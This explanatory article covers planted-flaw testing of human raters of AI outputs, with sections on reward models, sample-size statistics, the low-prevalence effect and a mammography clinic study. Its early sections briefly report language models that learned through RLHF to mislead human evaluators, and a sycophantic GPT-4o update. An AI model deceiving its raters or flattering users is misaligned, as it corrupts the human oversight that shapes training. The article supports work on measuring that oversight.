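# Choosing how often to plant flaws when testing human raters of AI outputs

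## Planted flaws as a test of the people who rate AI outputs

A planted flaw is an error that a tester deliberately adds to an AI system's output to see whether the human rater reviewing that output reports it. Raters' judgments help shape how later versions of the model behave, so a developer has good reason to ask what share of errors they miss. A tester can count the planted errors that nobody reports. Deciding how many to plant is harder, because a large number of planted errors changes the raters' job.

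### How ratings become training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 describes crowd workers who help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so only some of the exchanges were ratings.

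Ratings usually change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on curated examples of prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs written for the same prompt, and the developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any response a single score. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model. Feedback can also be scores against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where the reward cannot be verified directly.

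Reward models for comparisons generally rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired choices. It sets the probability that raters prefer response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that best match the choices. If raters split evenly, the two responses get nearly equal rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can come about in two ways. The responses may really be close in value, or one may be much worse in a way that takes effort to see. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, and Xing proves that no method of analysis can generally tell them apart from the choices alone.

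Training can reward a flaw that raters miss. For example, one answer to a medical question might be sound, while another gives the wrong dose but reads more smoothly. Assume that every rater who notices the error picks the sound answer, and that 90% of those who miss it prefer the smoother one. If 60% of raters miss the error, the flawed answer wins 54% of the comparisons. Its reward is then about 0.16 higher, and training pushes the model toward answers like it. If only 30% miss the error, the sound answer wins 73% of the comparisons. Its reward is then higher by about 1.0, which is no larger than the gap a moderate preference in style might produce.

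Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed something close to this on two tasks with known answers, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After RLHF, human approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer on the passage questions, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model. Wen and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, but for a person looking for flaws it is the miss rate. A rater's miss rate evidently depends on the model under review as well as on the rater, so a rate measured before a round of training may be out of date afterward.

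Something similar has happened in a released product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and on April 28 it began to reverse the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Those ordinary users may have liked the flaw rather than overlooked it, but their approval affected the model's behavior in the same way, through the reward.

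### Why the miss rate is hard to know

The miss rate is the share of flawed items that a rater accepts as sound. Calculating it requires knowing which items are flawed. Wen and colleagues knew because they had picked tasks with known answers. Tasks that people rate for AI training seldom come with an answer key, and when they do, a developer has less need for raters.

Agreement between raters is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for planted flaws. If three raters all habitually skip checking citations, they will agree that a response with an invented citation is fine. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), a theoretical treatment of several agents judging the same items, shows that the same pattern of votes is compatible with a range of accuracies. Statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene estimate each rater's error rate from the votes alone, but they assume that raters err independently once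 the true category is fixed, and that the hidden category the methods recover is quality. Nobody can test the second assumption from the votes alone. Many developers have not published even agreement figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most method sections lacked them.

Bad labels are also hard to detect after a reward model has been trained on them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few audits would detect. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising.

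Experts could re-review a random sample of outputs. This requires no assumptions about the raters, but it is expensive when flaws are rare. If 1% of outputs are flawed, experts who review 200 will find about two flawed ones, which is too few to estimate a miss rate.

Software testers have faced the same problem. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) credits the remedy to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a testing team seed errors in a program and another look for them. Suppose the second person finds 14 of 20 seeded errors and 14 unseeded ones. If they also found 70% of the unseeded errors, the program had about 20 of those, and about 6 have not been found. This estimate is valid only if seeded errors are as hard to find as the others. In practice, such estimates have succeeded for errors that are easy to find and failed for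 difficult ones.

### Running a planted-flaw test

The tester first draws outputs at random from those waiting for review. Hand-picked outputs would tend to be easy to edit, and raters might learn to recognize the type.

The next step, creating the flaw, takes most of the labor. Recent benchmarks that plant errors to test AI reviewers, rather than people, show how easily this step goes wrong. The first 100 errors that *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted in psychology papers were so basic that the benchmark was saturated immediately. It got better errors partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. *FLAWS* (2025) used AI models to write errors for scientific papers, then filtered out those that were invalid or too easy. The filtering kept 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5.

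A planted flaw also has to be a real flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which concerns the design of machine learning experiments, human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one before learning what the change was. They then judged the change valid, ambiguous or invalid. Without this kind of check, a tester may mark raters down for missing "errors" that a competent person would rightly let pass.

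The tester then puts the altered output back into the queue at a random position, in the same format as everything else. Raters may know that tests take place, but nothing should mark the test items as tests. The tester counts a catch only if the rater's report identifies the planted error. For example, if a response contains a planted arithmetic mistake and the rater complains only about its tone, the tester counts a miss.

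Finally, the tester removes the planted items and their ratings from the training data. The AI system did not write the flaw, and a rating that missed it would train the reward model to score it highly. The original version can go to another rater for an ordinary review.

Planted flaws work only when the question has a right answer, such as whether a date is wrong or a function is broken, and not when it is a matter of preference, such as whether the tone should be warmer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes using raters as evidence about matters of fact from other roles they can play, and planted flaws suit the first use. They don't help with value-laden judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings of this kind do not reflect stable preferences at all, and they recommend consistency checks, such as asking the same person to rate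 the same item twice.

Even for plain errors, the test's validity depends on how well a rater's score on planted flaws predicts their performance on natural ones, the errors that the AI system made itself. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that automated checks on answers to database questions held back between 70% and 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced unaided. Human raters may not show the same gap, but testers can't assume that they don't.

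### Seeding rate, number and prevalence

Suppose that raters carry out $N$ reviews. The seeding rate $s$ is the share of reviewed items that carry a planted flaw, and the number of planted flaws is $n = sN$. Neither is quite what the rater experiences. That is the prevalence, the share of all the items in front of the rater that are flawed for whatever reason. A share $s$ of the items is flawed because of the tester, and the remaining $1 - s$ contains natural flaws at the natural rate $p$, so

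$$\text{prevalence} = s + (1 - s)p.$$

A larger $n$ lets the tester estimate the miss rate more precisely, and a higher prevalence means the rater encounters flaws more often. Doubling the number of reviews at a fixed seeding rate doubles $n$ but doesn't change prevalence, while doubling the seeding rate raises both.

Take 2,000 reviews with a natural flaw rate of 1%, and suppose that raters miss 30% of the planted flaws:

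| | Seeding rate 1% | Seeding rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 20 | 400 |
| Misses | 6 | 120 |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 15 to 52% | 26 to 35% |
| Natural flaws among the other outputs | about 20 | about 16 |
| Prevalence | about 2% | about 21% |

At the lower rate, about half of the flawed outputs are planted. At the higher rate, 96% are, so a flaw that a rater finds was almost certainly planted.

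### How many planted flaws are enough

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With an observed miss rate $m$ and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{m + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

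The more familiar formula, $m \pm z\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$, is unreliable in small samples. If a rater catches all 20 planted flaws, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the rater's miss rate is certainly zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%.

For planning, the simpler formula is good enough. Solving it for the number of flaws that gives a margin of $d$ on either side yields

$$n = \frac{z^2\, m(1-m)}{d^2}.$$

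With a miss rate near 30%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 81 planted flaws, and a margin of 5 points requires about 323. Halving the margin requires four times as many flaws. In a set of 2,000 reviews, these are seeding rates of about 4% and 16%, which give flaw prevalences of about 5% and 17%. At a 1% seeding rate, a tester would need 8,100 reviews for the wider margin and 32,300 for the narrower.

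These are best cases, because the formulas treat every planted flaw as an independent trial. Flaws differ in difficulty, and an overall miss rate of 30% could combine 5% on blatant errors with 60% on subtle ones. The subtle ones are probably what matter for training, so the tester will want separate figures, but each figure then uses only part of the sample. If 20 flaws are spread over three levels of difficulty, two misses out of seven give an interval of 8 to 64%. The difficulty levels are also uncertain. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but warns that a grade may not mean the same difficulty for a mathematical error as for a faulty citation.

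Reusing flaws makes matters worse. Good ones are expensive to write, so a tester may show the same flaw to ten raters. If it happens to be an easy one, all ten will probably catch it, and the ten results carry much less information than results on ten different flaws. Where each flaw appears $k$ times and the results on one flaw have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

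If the 400 planted flaws are really 40 flaws used ten times each, with a correlation of 0.2 between uses of the same flaw, the effective number is about 143. The margin of error then grows from 4.5 points to 7.5. Showing the same flaw to one person twice is even worse, because the second showing partly tests memory.

Results can also cluster by person. Wu ran an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then had to justify the choice. In 20% of trials, four for each person, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, with a Wilson interval of 86.2 to 94.2%. That interval assumes the 200 swaps were independent, in which case about 34 of the 50 people should have missed all four, but 39 did. The difference could be chance, or a few people may have been more alert than the rest, in which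 case the interval should be somewhat wider.

### Misses, false alarms and the decision criterion

A rater who reports every output as flawed has a miss rate of zero, so the tester also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that a rater reports as flawed. That rater's false-alarm rate is 100%, while a careful rater has a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate.

The decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before reporting a flaw, lies between those extremes. Two raters may be equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones and still have different miss rates, because one reports a flaw on slight suspicion and the other waits until sure. In the standard model from psychology, each output raises some level of suspicion in the rater, and the rater reports a flaw when that level exceeds the criterion. The levels follow one bell curve for sound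 outputs and another, shifted upward, for flawed ones. If the two curves have the same spread, a rater who misses 30% of flaws and falsely flags 5% of sound outputs could cut the misses to 10% just by lowering the criterion. False alarms would then rise to about 19%, but someone looking only at the misses would conclude that the rater had become more skilled.

Measuring false alarms requires sound outputs, but some outputs without a planted flaw have other flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* handles this by also putting an unaltered copy of each paper through review, though that copy may still contain mistakes. In a live queue, experts can instead check the reports that raters make on unplanted outputs. In the example with a 1% seeding rate, a rater who misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs would file about 112 such reports, about 98 of them mistaken. Checking those reports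 is far less work than re-reviewing all 1,980 unplanted outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments. The low false-alarm rate shows that they were not simply objecting to everything, but it does not show whether they would have caught many more errors if they had objected more readily.

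### Few planted flaws or many

Sparse planting barely changes the rater's work, but in the example it cannot distinguish a rater who misses one flaw in six from one who misses half. Dense planting can, but it uses 400 reviews that yield no training data and raises the share of flawed outputs in the queue from one in a hundred to about one in five. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If this holds for raters of AI outputs, a miss rate of 30% measured at 21% prevalence could be precise and still be far below the same raters' miss rate for natural flaws in their ordinary work. Collecting more reviews eases this tradeoff, and a team can do so faster than one person. How densely to plant flaws depends on how strongly prevalence changes what raters miss and how wide an interval the developer can accept.

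## Laboratory searches in which only the target rate changed

Psychologists have measured the low-prevalence effect by showing people long series of images and asking whether each one contains a target. The psychologists change only the share of images with a target and keep the images equally difficult. If people miss more targets when that share falls, the cause must be the lower prevalence or something it brings about, such as boredom.

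### How much more people miss

The best-known of these experiments is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Untrained volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other everyday objects, a task loosely like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Wolfe and several colleagues followed this in 2007 with *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, which used simulated X-ray images of bags. People looking for guns and knives missed about 46% of them at 2% prevalence and about 20% at 50% prevalence. In 2013, Wolfe and others tested 125 newly trained airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners also found a smaller share of threats when at most 5% of bags contained one than when half did, so their training had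 not removed the effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of 1 to 30% with one of 40 to 60%. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The true average is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which is a common sign of publication bias.

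The shift also grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point between the two prevalence levels. If that held for raters, raising the seeding rate from 1% to 20% would loosen their criterion by about one standard deviation. But most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2 and 5%, and few were above 10%, so there is little direct evidence about the levels that dense planting produces. These were also image searches, and the effect may not carry over to people reading AI outputs.

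### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people adopt a stricter decision criterion and also stop searching sooner, so they never look at some of the targets. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms as well as increase misses. Stopping sooner should make answers faster on images without a target.

In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), twenty young adults looked for a tool among 3 to 18 objects. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 2% of trials, depending on the block. Only half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

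| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, no correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no correction key | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Misses with the key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Misses with the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The first two rows fit a stricter criterion almost exactly. In the standard model with two bell curves, sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the curves and $c$ is the position of the criterion:

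$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the share of targets that people report, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The group averages give a $d'$ of about 3.7 at all three levels, while $c$ rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. The match in $d'$ is partly luck, since the false-alarm rates are based on only about seven, four and six false alarms.

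There is also good evidence that people stop searching earlier when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that as prevalence falls, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" faster. This is more than a general tendency to rush the common answer. Wolfe and Van Wert also ran a baggage search at 98% prevalence, and Schneier quotes their summary in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. False alarms rose, but people did not answer "present" any faster, even though it was nearly always correct.

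A newer explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses at 10% prevalence. Mind wandering can't be the whole explanation, because people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence makes those answers faster. But if it explains much of the effect, shorter shifts might help raters as much as planting more flaws.

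### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff instead argued that people had often seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Among people who had the correction key, misses at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%, and prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. The response times also support their argument, because people who missed a rare target slowed down on the next image even though nobody had told them about the mistake.

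However, the correction group had only ten people, and they still missed 10% of targets at 2% prevalence, compared with 4% at 50%. A test this small could easily fail to detect a real difference. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave their result in the title of their 2009 reply, *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*. Slowing people down has not solved the problem either. When Wolfe's team penalized very fast answers in the 2007 baggage experiments, miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people might have waited before starting to search. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other failed remedies, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

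Hasty key presses probably explain some misses in fast, simple searches and fewer in slow ones. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment responded in less than three seconds on average, while a rater may spend minutes on an output. Fleck and Mitroff made the same point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. A later test in a working mammography clinic is better evidence about slow expert reading. In any case, letting raters revise a submitted review is easy and would keep these slips out of the miss rate.

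### Kinds of target that almost never appear

People can miss one kind of target because it is rare, even when targets in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about finding illegal items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of illegal item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

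Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each doubling of frequency added about the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for 92% of the variation. The items were different objects, so some may have been harder to see than others, but Becker and colleagues cite laboratory searches with more than one kind of target in which detection of each kind depended on its own frequency in the same way.

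A tester therefore needs to set a rate for each type of flaw as well as a total. If 20% of outputs carry a planted flaw, divided equally among 20 types, each type appears in 1% of outputs. If only 1% carry a planted flaw, each type appears in 0.05%. An uneven mix can instead make one type too common. If invented citations occur naturally in 0.2% of outputs and the tester plants them in another 5%, they become about 26 times as common. Raters may start checking every citation, and the tester would then underestimate how many invented citations raters miss in ordinary work.

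### What planted targets do to the search

Some researchers have added targets to try to improve detection. The 2007 baggage study tried seven changes to the task, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped. That change put short bursts of high-prevalence searching, with feedback, between long low-prevalence stretches without feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The newly trained screeners in the 2013 study also did better at low prevalence after a block in which half of the bags contained a threat.

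Becker and colleagues compared a burst with planted targets scattered through the whole task. Scattering is closer to what a tester of raters would do. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. In the scattered version, the researchers mixed in 50 more images, all with a T, and told the students after each one that a target had been present. This seeding rate of 17% raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. Both versions improved detection in the ordinary images by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed very rare.

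The benefit depended on the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, people found more of that letter in the ordinary images but no more of the other. In a third experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at objects resembling that letter but did not look at more objects overall, which may explain why the benefit was limited to the planted letter.

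A rater who sees many planted arithmetic errors could likewise start checking sums first and get better at finding natural arithmetic errors, but no better at finding invented citations. The measured miss rate would then be lower than the true rate for other types of flaws, and for arithmetic errors once the planting stops.

### When rarity makes people report more

Low prevalence can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Levari and colleagues use the term prevalence-induced concept change for this tendency to widen the idea of a target as targets become rare. Neither warnings nor offers of money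 for staying consistent prevented it.

One of their experiments used written material, which makes it more relevant to raters. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A rater who rarely sees a serious error might begin to report awkward phrasing or a debatable emphasis as a flaw, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

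Feedback appears to determine which effect occurs. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment, testing the same people with and without feedback. When prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, people became stricter about what counted as blue if they were told after each dot whether they were right, and looser if they were not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and so say "yes" less.

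The conference presentation *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended this to visual search. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%, and stopped searching sooner when an image had no target. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms at the lower prevalence. Dense planting would produce a prevalence of 20%, which was still low enough to change behavior relative to 80%.

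Withholding feedback does not always prevent the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving feedback, as did Dewis and colleagues. Fleck and Mitroff did tell people the prevalence before each stretch of images, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the effect can occur without feedback when people know how common targets are. Raters who know that a model seldom makes serious errors may therefore be reluctant from the start to report one.

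### Telling raters what they missed

In most of these experiments, participants received feedback after every image, so at low prevalence they were usually told that there had been no target. A tester knows the answer only for planted flaws, so raters told about their misses would always learn that a flaw had been present. The laboratory findings do not imply that such feedback would make raters miss more, because it would make flaws seem common.

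Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments that are closer to this situation. In one, researchers falsely told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and detection improved. In the other, a simulated mammography task, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. Telling raters about planted flaws they missed would probably have a similar effect, reducing misses but increasing false alarms. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback when the aim is to improve detection, and airport systems that project fictional threats into bags provide it.

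When a test is meant to measure how raters ordinarily perform, it is better to give feedback only after the test is over, but that feedback may still affect the next test. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had become stricter with feedback stayed strict after it stopped, and *How one block of trials influences the next* found similar carry-over in judgments of skin lesions. A developer that tests raters every month and tells them what they missed each time is measuring raters whose behavior has already been changed by earlier tests.

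## Cancers slipped into a mammography clinic at a very low rate

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer do slow, expert work, and their targets are far rarer than those in most laboratory searches. At one large teaching hospital, about 0.3% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) showed cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted known cases in that hospital's ordinary queue, slowly enough that the work hardly changed. They later showed the same cases to some of the same radiologists in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers.

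### Getting test cases into a real queue

Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the women in the other 50 cases had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years afterward. Birdwell's team gave each case an invented name, date of birth and identification number, attached a suitable history, and kept the results out of the official records. Over nine months they added the cases to batches that 14 radiologists read a few hours or days after the scans. Only one radiologist read each case.

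The radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported recognizing a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. They did so for 35 of the planted cancers and 10 of the planted cancer-free cases, or about three notices per radiologist. They received no notice when they missed a cancer, so the feedback could not have made cancer seem more common the way announcing missed targets can.

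The planted cancers were real ones from other patients. Some came from mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal one or two years before another screening found the cancer, and Birdwell could see the lesion in hindsight. Testers of AI raters could similarly take an old output in which an error has since been found and put it, unaltered, into the queue of a rater who has not seen it. This avoids the risk that invented errors look different from the model's own, but it limits the test to errors that somebody eventually found.

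Planting cancers raised their prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. Those two figures imply roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms over the nine months and a seeding rate of about 0.7%. Planted cancers outnumbered natural ones by more than two to one, but radiologists still read about 100 mammograms for every cancer.

### More misses in the clinic than in the laboratory

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the planting ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours. Excluding any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, they missed 12% of the cancers. Birdwell had picked the cancers to cover a range of types and difficulty, so the 30% is not the hospital's ordinary miss rate. The comparison between the two settings doesn't depend on that choice, because both used the same cases.

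At least one laboratory reader caught each of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, and all six caught the same seven. Surprisingly, six of those seven were rated in the top two levels of difficulty, compared with three of the other eight. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a tester's own ratings of how hard planted flaws are to find.

The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher laboratory rate is consistent with a looser decision criterion at high prevalence, but a change in criterion alone does not explain both the false-alarm and miss rates. In the standard model with two bell curves, sensitivity $d'$ was about 1.4 in the clinic and about 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, a false-alarm rate of 27% would have gone with a miss rate of about 23%,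 but the laboratory readers missed only 12%. They may have searched more thoroughly, since people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Chance may also have distorted the clinic's false-alarm rate, which is based on 10 of 50 cases and has a 95% interval of 11 to 33%.

### Prevalence or the setting

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Varying only prevalence was not feasible, because raising it in the clinic to even 10% would have alerted the radiologists at once, and a laboratory test near 1% would have required them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

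Their main defense is that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the extra misses there. This is reasonable, but it overlooks the effect of false alarms. A false alarm in the clinic calls a healthy woman back for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences for a patient. That difference alone could make radiologists more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, whatever the prevalence.

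Studies that compared readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory disagree about the laboratory's effect. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had read earlier in the clinic. On average they performed better in the clinic, which makes it harder to blame the clinic setting for the misses that Evans and colleagues found. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, did the same with ten readers and saw signs of higher sensitivity in the test, though the change was not significant. Their design favored that result because, where they could, they built each reader's set from ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed. Some of those misses were presumably bad luck that was unlikely to recur in the test.

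*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a larger comparison, found a much bigger change in false alarms. It used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening program, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original screening had missed 39% of the cancers, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When three radiologists reread the mammograms as a single list, without AI assistance, they missed 19% of the cancers but raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy women. These radiologists were not the original readers and had no earlier images or patient histories, so the higher prevalence may not explain the whole change.

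In both hospitals, the miss rate on a list that was half cancers was less than half the rate in ordinary screening. A developer who tested raters on a list that was half flawed outputs, and assumed the same miss rate in ordinary work, could underestimate their misses by a similar factor.

Even with so few planted cancers, the test may have slightly understated the clinic's usual miss rate. Planting them raised prevalence from 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues thought was unlikely to matter. But the miss rate was 18 percentage points higher at 1% prevalence than at 50%, or about 3 points for each halving. If it kept rising by a similar amount with each halving, as it did for illegal items in the Airport Scanner game, it would be another 5 or 6 points higher at 0.3%, or about 36% on the same cancers. With only 50 cancers, the study could not have detected a difference of that size.

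### Four cancers for each radiologist

Planting so few cases made the estimated miss rate imprecise. The radiologists missed 15 of 50 cancers, which gives a 95% interval of 19 to 44%. This estimate describes the whole practice, because the daily workflow determined who read which case and Evans and colleagues therefore treated the 14 radiologists as a single observer.

Each radiologist read about eight planted cases, of which roughly four were cancers. A radiologist who missed one of the four would have an observed miss rate of 25%, with an interval of 5 to 70%. Catching all four would still leave an interval of 0 to 49%, so a perfect score is compatible with missing almost half of all such cancers.

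Ranking the radiologists would have been misleading. Suppose all 14 had the same true miss rate of 30% and each read four planted cancers. On average, three or four of them would catch every cancer, and about one would miss at least three. A manager who saw those scores might praise the first group and retrain the unlucky one, even though they were all equally skilled.

Each radiologist was shown fewer than four planted cancers in nine months. At that rate, collecting the roughly 81 needed for a margin of error of 10 percentage points would take about 17 years, and the radiologist's skill would probably change in that time. Evans and colleagues suggest planting cancers routinely to audit both individuals and groups, but at their rate only group audits are practical.

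Assessing readers on naturally occurring cancers is no quicker. Soh and colleagues put the incidence at about seven per 1,000 women and note that an audit of clinical results can take years to show whether a reader meets national standards.

In the laboratory session, each of the six radiologists read nearly 50 cancers they had not seen before, in about three hours. A radiologist who missed 6 of 50 would have an interval of 6 to 24% for the miss rate, which is narrow enough to be useful. But this measures how well the radiologist does when half the cases are cancers, a far higher share than in any screening clinic.

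### Whether denser tests still rank people correctly

A dense test could give the wrong miss rate for every rater and still rank them correctly, if high prevalence loosened every rater's criterion for flagging a flaw by about the same amount. The developer could then use sparse planting to estimate the team's miss rate and a separate dense test to find the weakest raters.

*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) checked whether radiologists' rankings on such tests matched their rankings at work. The study randomly assigned 83 radiologists to one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set of 110 about two years later. Each set contained either 15 or 30 cancers, which experts had graded as obvious, intermediate or subtle. The radiologists knew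 that cancers were more common than usual but not how common.

The researchers compared each person's sensitivity on the test (the share of flawed cases caught, or one minus the miss rate) with their sensitivity in ordinary practice. They scored the test in two ways. One score counted only cancers, and the other counted every woman an expert panel would have called back for further tests, including some who turned out to be healthy. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

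| Test set | Cancers | Share of cancers graded subtle | Radiologists compared | Correlation, scored by expert recall (95% interval) | Correlation, cancers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13% | 16 | 0.07 (−0.44 to 0.54) | −0.11 |
| 2 | 15 | 33% | 16 | 0.35 (−0.17 to 0.72) | 0.19 |
| 5 | 15 | 33% | 20 | 0.44 (0.00 to 0.74) | 0.44 |
| 3 | 30 | 13% | 11 | −0.10 (−0.66 to 0.53) | 0.38 |
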